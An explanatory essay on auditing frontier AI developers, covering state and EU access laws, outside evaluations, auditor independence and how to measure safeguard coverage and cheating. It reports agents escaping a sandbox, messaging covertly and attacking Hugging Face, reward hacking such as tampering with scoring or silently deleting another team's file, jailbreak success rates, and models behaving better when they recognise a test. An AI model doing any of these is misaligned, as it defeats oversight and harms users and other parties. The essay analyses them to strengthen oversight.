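The Los Angeles inspectors could open every database connected with the police programs they reviewed. Nobody has a similar standing right over American AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced general-purpose AI models. Developers let some outsiders test their models, and three states have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans. European Union officials have been able to demand the models themselves since August 2026.

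### Who may examine a developer

The laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their wording. Their main requirements apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such a company must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report serious incidents to the state.

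California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives no official or auditor a right to inspect anything (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state can read what a developer publishes and confidential summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that breaks its own framework, but would first have to learn of the violation. The law firm Akerman noted that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their frameworks.

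New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill as introduced required third-party auditors and let the attorney general read unredacted safety plans. Legislators dropped the auditors. Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay the office's costs. The office may write rules requiring more information, so it could still add something close to an audit. It is starting small, and Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire in September, three months before the law takes effect.

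Illinois's law is the only one of the three to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published.

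Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code promise to let outside evaluators test their most advanced models. The European Commission also has binding powers. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, it may evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents do not settle whether it has complied or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials may request the source code, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and any level of access that the company gives its own employees.

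American federal officials formally depend on developers' cooperation for access to AI models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called this licensing in practice, because the Commerce Department had used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

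| Rules | Who examines the developer | What they may see | Who picks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State officials read filings | Published documents and confidential summaries | The state |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A state office reads filings | The same, plus anything that later rules add | The state |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | A private auditor, once a year | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer |
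| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators | The model, and information about it | The developer |
| EU AI Act, since August 2026 | The Commission or its experts | Documents, the model, weights and source code | The Commission |
| US federal framework | The government | Models before release | The government |

### What evaluators have seen

METR, a nonprofit in California, tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Anyone can run such tests through the interface that a developer sells to the public, but only after the model's release. For *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), METR had access to the model about four weeks before its release. Its staff could read the reasoning that the model writes out before answering, which OpenAI hides from ordinary users. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model.

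METR's conclusions depended partly on these answers. If a developer has trained a model in a way that makes it disguise its reasoning, an evaluator will learn little from reading that reasoning. METR could ask OpenAI about this but could not look through its training records, whereas Chicago's inspector general could check what senior police staff said against documents.

METR disclosed that its GPT-5 report needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publication, which it said was not true of any other report on its website. Companies may reasonably want to check a report for secrets, but requiring approval from communications staff goes beyond that.

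METR also assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage the company's work, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. This comes closer to a police audit because the reviewers checked a company's claims about itself, not only its product's abilities.

The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, has no regulation to enforce, so it too depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the institute's staff looked for ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The staff could study prototypes of the safeguards and read the reasoning of the software that monitors users. An outsider using the public interface sees only that a request failed and has to guess which safeguard stopped it.

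The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) would make this kind of access routine. Under the code, evaluators should have enough time, at least 20 business days for most risks, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version matters because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain how to make them if someone gets past the refusal. Evaluators should also get access to the model's internal calculations where appropriate. Signatories may not store or analyze the evaluators' test questions without permission, since a developer that kept them could train its next model to pass the tests.

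A comment on the draft code in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected that "non-restrictive" access for evaluators went far beyond current norms, under which developers chose a few assessors and set strict security conditions. The comment described the norms fairly, but developers had set them. The final code calls for "adequate" access, with security measures to match.

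Signatories can skip outside evaluation if a model is about as safe as an earlier model that has been through the process. They can also skip it if they search early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and find none. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged that very few people were qualified to evaluate the most advanced models, so developers may be able to use the second exemption quite often.

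Nearly all this access is to the model, and a tester can know a model well without knowing how the company behaves. Suppose a developer's software flags 1,000 conversations a day as possible requests for help with weapons. The company's rules require staff to read all of them, but staff read only 150. A clerk with the log of flagged conversations would find the 850 unread ones in a morning, but an evaluator would not discover them even with the model's weights, its reasoning and a month of testing time.

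### The case for opening operating records

The police audits suggest a reason to give auditors that log. Inspectors general found most of the failures through operating records and interviews. AI developers hold similar records, so auditors with a legal right to see them and question staff would find similar failures.

The inspectors in Los Angeles, Chicago and New York got their evidence by using the powers of their offices, not through public-records requests. A legislature can create such powers over a private company, as the EU has done. This responds to one objection to comparing police departments with AI developers, which is that the police are a public body. They keep records partly because the law requires it, and the public can demand copies, but it generally cannot demand a private company's records.

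Public-records laws mattered more to people without official powers. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had to sue for the checklist that explained the chronic offender list, and reporters at The Markup obtained Plainfield's patrol records from the city. All three state laws exempt AI developers' confidential filings from public-records requests. Illinois also exempts the auditor's working papers if the state obtains them. An official audit may therefore be the only check on a developer, with no way for journalists or campaigners to test it against the same evidence.

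A better reason to doubt that the pattern carries over is that the police tools were simple, and the harm came mostly from what officers did with them. An advanced AI model can be dangerous in itself, and its developer may not know how, in which case the danger won't be in any record. The Dutch inspectors found the swapped formulas in OxRec by recalculating its results, not by reading memos. Records and interviews would probably reveal a smaller share of the failures at an AI developer than they did in policing, but they would still reveal some that testing cannot, such as the unread conversations.

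The closest match to a police order at an AI developer is the company's framework. A gunshot alert corresponds to an automatic warning about a user, and the officers' outcome code to the note a reviewer makes before closing the case. The decision to release a model should leave behind test results, a risk assessment and someone's approval. A company has to do most of these things to follow its framework, but it may not keep a usable record of them.

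A recital of the EU code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, warns that information about a serious incident "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company becomes aware of the incident. The code therefore asks signatories to keep track of relevant information in advance. The state laws require less. A developer that blacks out part of a published document must keep the full version for five years, but nothing in the three texts explicitly requires it to keep the test logs behind the document. Los Angeles police stations that had thrown away their bulletins could not show auditors what officers had been told, and a developer could lawfully end up in the same position.

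The most revealing records also contain other people's data. A log of flagged conversations includes what users typed, perhaps about an illness or a client's lawsuit, and those users did not agree to let a state auditor read it. Police files raise the same problem, usually in a worse form. The people listed in CalGang had not agreed either, but California's auditors had to read their files to find entries that lacked evidence.

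An auditor can also learn a lot without reading conversations. Dates and outcome codes are enough to work out how many warnings came in, how many a person reviewed and how long each took. To judge whether the reviewers were right, the auditor could read a small random sample on the company's premises with the names removed. Chicago's inspector general read 72 stop reports for a similar purpose. Removing names will not always hide who a user is, and some business customers' contracts may forbid even this limited reading, so the law would have to settle in advance whether the auditor may do it.

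Trade secrets and security are the most serious obstacle to the last step of the argument, that a legal right of access would expose failures. Anyone who steals a model's weights has a copy of the model, and a list of ways around its safeguards would help anyone who wants to misuse it. Each additional person with access adds some risk. The Los Angeles Police Department had secrets too, but a leak of its patrol logs would not have given a foreign government the department's capabilities.

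Illinois lets the developer protect its secrets by imposing security rules on its auditor. The company can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on site. These limits weaken the audit. The Los Angeles inspectors could see how brief most visits to PredPol boxes were because they had downloaded a month of records and could sort them. An auditor reading the same log on a company screen, without a copy and with few notes, would probably have noticed only that some visits were short and others long.

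A developer could remove most of this problem by letting auditors run their own calculations on its computers and take away only the totals. The Illinois law permits that but does not require it. The developer chooses the restrictions, and the auditor has no obvious body to appeal to except a court. The audit report must describe its methods and the kind of information reviewed, so the auditor could at least tell readers how much the restrictions limited the audit.

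The Illinois text also leaves unclear whether the auditor may question staff. It grants access to "materials" and does not mention interviews. Yet the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether its senior safety staff have real authority, which probably cannot be done from documents alone. Interviews produced some of the most telling findings in Chicago, such as a district commander's belief that almost everyone with a risk score had gang ties.

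Whistleblower protections do not fill this gap. California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger or a violation, and require large developers to run an anonymous channel for them. But a whistleblower has to believe that something is wrong, and the Chicago commander did not. He misunderstood what the scores meant, which came out because someone asked him.

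### Frameworks that nobody can break

Access helps only if the auditor has rules to check the records against. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law's section on frameworks, so most of the rules come from the developer's own framework. New York's inspectors likewise had to check the police department against its own 36 surveillance policies, and they found most of them too vague to audit.

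In its framework, a developer might promise to "evaluate new models and apply appropriate mitigations before release," or it might promise to run its weapons tests on the final version of each model at least ten days before release and have a named executive sign the results. If an auditor discovers that staff ran the tests only on an earlier version, the developer has clearly violated the second promise. Under the first, it can reply that it did evaluate the model and considered the mitigations appropriate.

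All three states can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company takes on more legal risk by making specific promises than vague ones. New York's drafters may have anticipated this, since developers there must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while in California and Illinois they need only describe how they "approach" it. New York's office can also write rules to carry out the law. However, the only state with auditors is one of the two with the looser wording.

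Even if a developer's framework is vague, the Illinois auditor could still check the developer's public claims. The section under audit also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company said that outside experts tested a model before release, for example, the auditor could look for evidence of the testing in the company's files. New York's inspectors checked the police drone policy in much the same way.

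### Who picks the auditor and who can end the access

A developer in Illinois will choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. Those rules might exclude a firm like the one that evaluated LASER after helping to design it. The auditor still has an incentive to please the developer, which can hire another firm the next year without needing a reason. If an audit costs $1 million and the auditor hopes to return for nine more years, $9 million in future fees depends on the developer's goodwill.

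Companies on American stock exchanges also pay their financial auditors, and the system works well enough for most investors to rely on it. But since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, a separate board has inspected those auditors and can punish them. Illinois has created no such body for AI auditors. Its main safeguard is that the developer must publish the report, with redactions, and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The report must list the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they have.

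The developer also decides what to redact. It must explain each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret. State officials can ask to see the report, but the text entitles them only to a redacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. If an auditor finds an embarrassing failure in a secret process, the company may be the main reader of the full and honest account.

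Developers also appoint their own evaluators under the EU code, but the code defines independence more strictly. An evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. A small firm that earns most of its income from one developer would probably fail this test but pass the one in Illinois, since earning fees from a company is not the same as having a stake in it.

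METR has avoided the problem of fees by not accepting payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it does use free access to models and computing credits from them. It still depends on the companies to grant access voluntarily, and they can end that access without refusing a request, by not inviting METR again. The New York City inspector general must publish a count of the police department's refusals, but no public body counts the evaluations that AI developers have declined to allow.

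Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission decides when an evaluation happens and picks the experts. It must consider their ties to the developer and its rivals over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object to an expert but cannot veto one. The developer must supply access by a deadline, and officials can make it switch off any logging that would show what they are testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), these rules took effect on August 10, 2026. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

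Legal power of this kind depends on the staff who use it. Christoph described the EU unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cited a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 people by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called for 100. They recommended the UK AI Security Institute as the model for hiring, citing its own head-hunters, trips to California and unusually high pay for government work. The institute has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though it lacks the Commission's power to compel them to do anything. The Commission has struggled to hire.

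### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 already makes companies hire their own algorithm auditors. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and largely decides who advances. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have needed a bias audit by an independent auditor within the past year, and have had to post a summary of the results on their websites and notify applicants.

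The audit is mostly division. If the software passes 400 of 1,000 men and 150 of 500 women, the selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The auditor does the same for racial groups and for combinations of sex and race. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although this would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

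In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The 373 employers without audit reports did not necessarily break the law. Some used no software covered by the law, and others could decide that theirs did not influence decisions enough to count. Employers make that judgment themselves and do not have to publish it, so an outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

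For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people involved in the audits. Auditors had trouble getting data from the employers and from the companies that sold the software. They also disagreed about what made an audit legitimate, and the law did not define an independent auditor clearly enough to settle the question. Illinois has addressed part of these problems by giving its auditors a legal claim to the materials.

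The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who also audits city agencies, reviewed its work in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's help line, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department. Complaints would have been rare even if the calls had been routed correctly, because applicants rejected by software seldom know that software was involved.

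The same design would probably work better for AI developers, mainly because there are so few of them. The EU chapter was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and one official could check that many websites in an afternoon. New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have registered. From 2028, anyone will be able to compare the Illinois list with the developers' websites and see whose audit is missing, which nobody can do for employers in New York City.

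A company that should have registered but hasn't is harder to spot. Revenue is often public, but only the developer knows how much computing it used to train a model. California has recognized this difficulty and told its Department of Technology to consider, when proposing changes to the definitions, whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered.

The comptroller's staff found the 17 cases under Local Law 144 because they checked the regulator's work against the companies themselves. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue over a missing or inadequate audit. If the attorney general accepted every report, the public could not tell whether the reports were sound or the office was missing most of the problems. A second auditor with the right to repeat a sample of the audits could find out.

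### Standards and licenses for auditors

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Accountants' standards cover how to draw a sample, document evidence and handle a disagreement with a client, but not how much testing a company needs before it can conclude that a model won't help someone build a weapon. Two competent auditors could apply the Illinois law to the same developer and reach opposite conclusions about whether it had "substantially complied."

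In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) proposed a scale of four assurance levels to make audits easier to compare. At the lowest level, auditors spend a limited time on a system and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they verify continuously, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all advanced AI and moving to the next level soon for the most capable models.

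A scale like this would tell readers how far to trust an auditor's approval. The police audits fell somewhere in the middle. The Los Angeles inspectors checked the department's patrol figures against a second system, but they did not test for deliberate deception, which would have been hard to distinguish from carelessness in a department with careless records. The proposal's weakness is that the higher levels need access that no American law yet provides, so a developer would have to grant it voluntarily.

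Whether AI auditors should need a license is now a political question. In October 2026 Politico published an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would not require evaluators to have one. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

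The experience with hiring software supports licensing auditors. When anyone can call themselves an auditor, clients can shop for the most agreeable one. A licensed auditor has a license to lose, which is worth more than any single client. But there are so few qualified evaluators that a slow or expensive licensing process could leave only the largest accounting firms, and the nonprofits that developed many of the tests might not qualify. A government could also revoke the license of an evaluator whose findings embarrass a favored company. Having an independent board grant licenses, and revoke them only for stated reasons after a public hearing, would reduce that danger.

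Licensing would not solve the shortage of qualified auditors. Illinois expects its auditors to have worked with experts in the safety of advanced models, and many of those experts have worked for the developers. Some may still own shares in a former employer. The Illinois audit report must disclose such conflicts, but the law does not bar people who have them from the audit. A strict ban might leave nobody who knew what to examine.

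## Measurement in the oversight of AI developers

Even an independent auditor with full access to an AI developer needs something to measure. Most findings in the police audits came from four checks. The auditors asked whether practice matched the written rules, whether anyone used the tool as its designers intended, which version of the tool a result described, and what total each percentage was based on. An auditor could try all four on an AI developer, and outsiders began to do so in 2026.

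### Comparing a developer with its own rules

An auditor with a written rule and a record of what people did can check whether they followed the rule. AI developers have written such rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025.

The fullest outside check so far concerned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's (2026) summary of the July version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees or expects its models improving at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI's own work is a plausible cause.

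In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it suspected was too high, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

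METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The evidence can't settle whether Anthropic misapplied its rule. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the speedup by October at about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

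The Los Angeles inspectors could count a chronic offender's points because each point stood for an arrest or a stop. Nobody can count a speedup. It has to be estimated, and the answer depends on the indicator and the baseline. A rule with a number in it is therefore no easier to audit than a vague one unless the number refers to something that leaves a record. Anthropic could fix part of this by writing down which way doubt counts. If the threshold applied as soon as the upper end of the estimate reached two, a range of 1.3 to 3 would have triggered it. (The company could fairly object that, with a range this wide, the rule would go off long before research had really doubled in speed.)

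Readers have to take much of the judgment in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same files might have reached a different view.

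Other outside checks were less thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in an argument but cannot discover that a fact in it is wrong. Finding such gaps is still useful. In May, after reading Anthropic's February report and some unpublished material, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

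People with no access to a developer can check only what it has published. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can see that a document is missing, but only OpenAI's files could show whether its staff had done the assessment and kept it private or had never done it.

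### What would count as dosage

A safeguard protects only the traffic it runs on, so an auditor should find out how much a developer uses it before judging how well it works. In Los Angeles, auditors had patrol logs for measuring how much the police used their predictive tool.

A failure at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how far practice can drift from design. The company was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Beforehand, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, although the design isolated them and allowed for no messages. An auditor would probably have approved the sandbox after reading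 a description of it, but would have seen the problem by counting messages in the network log.

Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

The record that would play the part of dosage is a log with one line for every request to a model. Each line would give the time, the model version, the route by which the request arrived, which safeguards checked it and with what result, and whether a person looked at it. Dividing the lines with a completed check by all the lines gives the share of traffic covered. Here is a day at an imaginary developer:

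| Route | Requests | Checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own app | 60 million | 60 million | 100% |
| Business customers' software | 30 million | 27 million | 90% |
| Agents working for the company's staff | 10 million | 2 million | 20% |
| Total | 100 million | 89 million | 89% |

The imaginary developer could truthfully report that its safeguards cover 89 percent of traffic. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI, and this developer checks only one in five requests on its internal route. The auditor would also have to ask what the developer counts as "checked". Suppose the software logs a check when it sends a request to the safeguard, then lets the request through if no answer arrives within half a second. On a busy day, millions of requests would go through unexamined but still be logged as checked, a problem similar to that of the parked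 patrol cars.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on monitoring inside the company covers software that reviews agents' work afterward, measures that block actions immediately, evaluations of the monitoring, and its limitations. An auditor would need to know how much of the work is monitored as well as how the monitoring performs in such evaluations. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the bad behavior in the work it reviews, but reviews only a fifth of the work, catches 18 percent overall. Competing companies have shown that they will submit to a joint review of their own AI use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

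The developer also has to keep the log until the auditor arrives. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Privacy is a good reason to delete conversations early, but it is a weaker reason to delete the log, because a line recording that a check ran at 3:15 contains nothing that the user typed.

### Auditing last year's models

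An audit result describes the version the auditor examined. In Chicago, both evaluations of the risk scores came out after the police had replaced the version evaluated or ended the program.

A hypothetical developer releases a model on the first day of every second month, starting in January, and withdraws each one after a year, so it always has six models in use. An auditor begins on January 1, 2028, examines the six models in use that day, and publishes a report on June 1. The next report is due on June 1, 2029.

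| Date | Models in use that the latest report covers |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2028 | 4 of 6 |
| July 1, 2028 | 3 of 6 |
| September 1, 2028 | 2 of 6 |
| November 1, 2028 | 1 of 6 |
| January 1 to May 31, 2029 | 0 of 6 |

On average over the year, the report covers 1.3 of the six models, always the oldest, which most customers have probably stopped using.

Real release dates are no kinder to auditors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, lists three Google models dated November 10, 12 and 18, 2026, and two OpenAI models dated November 17. That makes five models from two companies in nine days. METR's reviews of Anthropic are quick by the standards of auditing, and they still lag:

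| What METR reviewed | Date of the material | Review published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | February 11, 2026 | March 12 | 29 days |
| August report, misalignment section | Models as of July 15 | October 20 | 97 days |
| August report, automated research section | Models as of July 15 | November 5 | 113 days |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after the last of these reviews. Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even the month between July 15 and the August report would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seemed long.

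Audit results can go out of date because a new version of a model may behave differently from the old one. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. Anthropic's policy also changes. New versions took effect on April 29, May 26 and July 8, 2026, the last a week before the August report's assessment date. An auditor checking the whole year would have to judge each decision by the version in force at the time. Anthropic makes this feasible by posting every version with the changes marked, which Chicago's police did not do for their scores.

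A longer audit doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI invited six evaluators from the nonprofit Apollo Research to spend four months inside the company. In December 2026, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the evaluators' scope to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization.

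It is best to audit the developer's procedure and leave most testing of models to quicker methods. Suppose a developer promises a final safety test before every release and makes six releases in a year. An auditor can check whether staff ran the test each time, and if they skipped two, that is useful to know about the seventh release, which the auditor has never seen. A developer could still follow its procedure perfectly and release a model that is dangerous in a way the procedure doesn't cover, so someone also needs to run short standard tests on each new model. Gray Swan's tracker, for example, went public on December 1 with results for the OpenAI models dated November 17, two weeks earlier.

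### What a cheating rate is a rate of

A percentage means little until the reader knows what it is a percentage of. This applies even to Gray Swan's best-known figures, which look simple. The company measured how often AI agents cheat at assigned tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, with 18 other models in between.

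According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 computing environments and repeated every variant five times. Cheating meant tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

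The denominator is the number of runs in situations that Gray Swan designed to reveal cheating. Ordinary users also give agents many tasks with no shortcut worth taking. The next table shows a company that gives an agent a million tasks a day. It assumes that when a task has a shortcut worth taking, the agent cheats as often as it did in the tests.

| Model | Cheating rate in the tests | Cheating a day if 1 task in 10 has a shortcut | If 1 task in 1,000 has one |
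|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 800 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 4,100 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 62,800 | 628 |

The tests give the company good reason to choose the first model over the third, but it can't use them to predict whether there will be eight incidents a day or 800. It could estimate how common shortcuts are by having someone read a random sample of its tasks.

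Even the ranking depends on the mix of scenarios, which all count equally. An average of 4 percent could come from a model that cheats occasionally in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in a single scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work consists mostly of that scenario would see the second model cheat far more than 4 percent of the time. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small gaps between models may be chance, though the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large for that.

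The tests would still be useful if the rate of cheating in ordinary use were low. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that cheating on low-stakes tasks predicts trouble on higher-stakes ones. To support this argument, Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior.

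In Gray Swan's November contest, people tried to talk AI models into breaking their safety rules, and 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179, or 26 percent, succeeded at least once. A developer will prefer the first figure, but the second is more useful to someone worried about a determined criminal. Participants made more than 1,200 attempts each on average. If every attempt had had the same 2.8 percent chance, practically all who tried that often would have succeeded, so most of the breaks must have come from a skilled or especially persistent minority.

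Studies of cheating on cybersecurity tests vary even more. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) lists an earlier audit that found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and another that found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Its own study of 22 models found cheating in 37.1 percent of passes. The models passed 41.5 percent of attempts, but only 26.1 percent honestly, so cheated passes made up 15.4 percent of all attempts. Counting cheated passes as a share of attempts instead of passes cuts the rate by more than half, but this doesn't come close to explaining the gap with 0.3 percent, which must be due more to differences in the models and in how hard the auditors looked.

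*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested. This result is a share of models, so a model that cheated once would count the same as one that cheated constantly. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, reports that the site had collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 121 of which it classed as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be converted to a rate because nobody outside the developers knows how many tasks went smoothly. The developers could supply that number without disclosing any conversations.

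### Models that recognize a test

Police officers might behave better on the day an inspector visits, but they couldn't change the January patrol logs. An AI model can sometimes tell that a task is a test, and may then behave differently. In its August report, Anthropic listed among the limitations of its case that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe."

Suppose a model cheats in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes seven tests in ten. Testers will see it cheat in 3 percent of runs. If its successor is just as dishonest but recognizes nine tests in ten, they will see it cheat in 1 percent and conclude that the developer has made progress. The drop in measured cheating from Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 could in principle have happened this way, though there is no evidence that it did.

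Auditors can get around some of this by using records of ordinary work, as the Los Angeles inspectors did. Auditors would apply the testers' definition of cheating to a random sample of tasks that the model did for real customers, then compare the two rates. A model that treated every customer's request as a possible test would behave well everywhere, which is the goal. Cheating is harder to detect in customers' tasks, because testers know where they left the shortcut in their own tests, whereas skillful cheating in a customer's task may look like success. Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't help much, since most of the five models that the British testers asked did not admit to it.

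### Tests that wear out

A count of burglaries means much the same in 2018 as in 2011, but an AI benchmark score can become less meaningful over time because models, in effect, study the test. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a leading test of whether a model could fix real software, had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page about the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring flaws that let agents score well without doing the task, and built a program that searches benchmarks for them.

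Tests, like other measuring instruments, need to be checked and eventually replaced. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Outsiders then can't judge whether the items are fair, so an independent reviewer should see them in confidence. When a new test replaces an old one, the testers should run both on the same models for a while, or no one will know whether a change in the score came from the models or the test.

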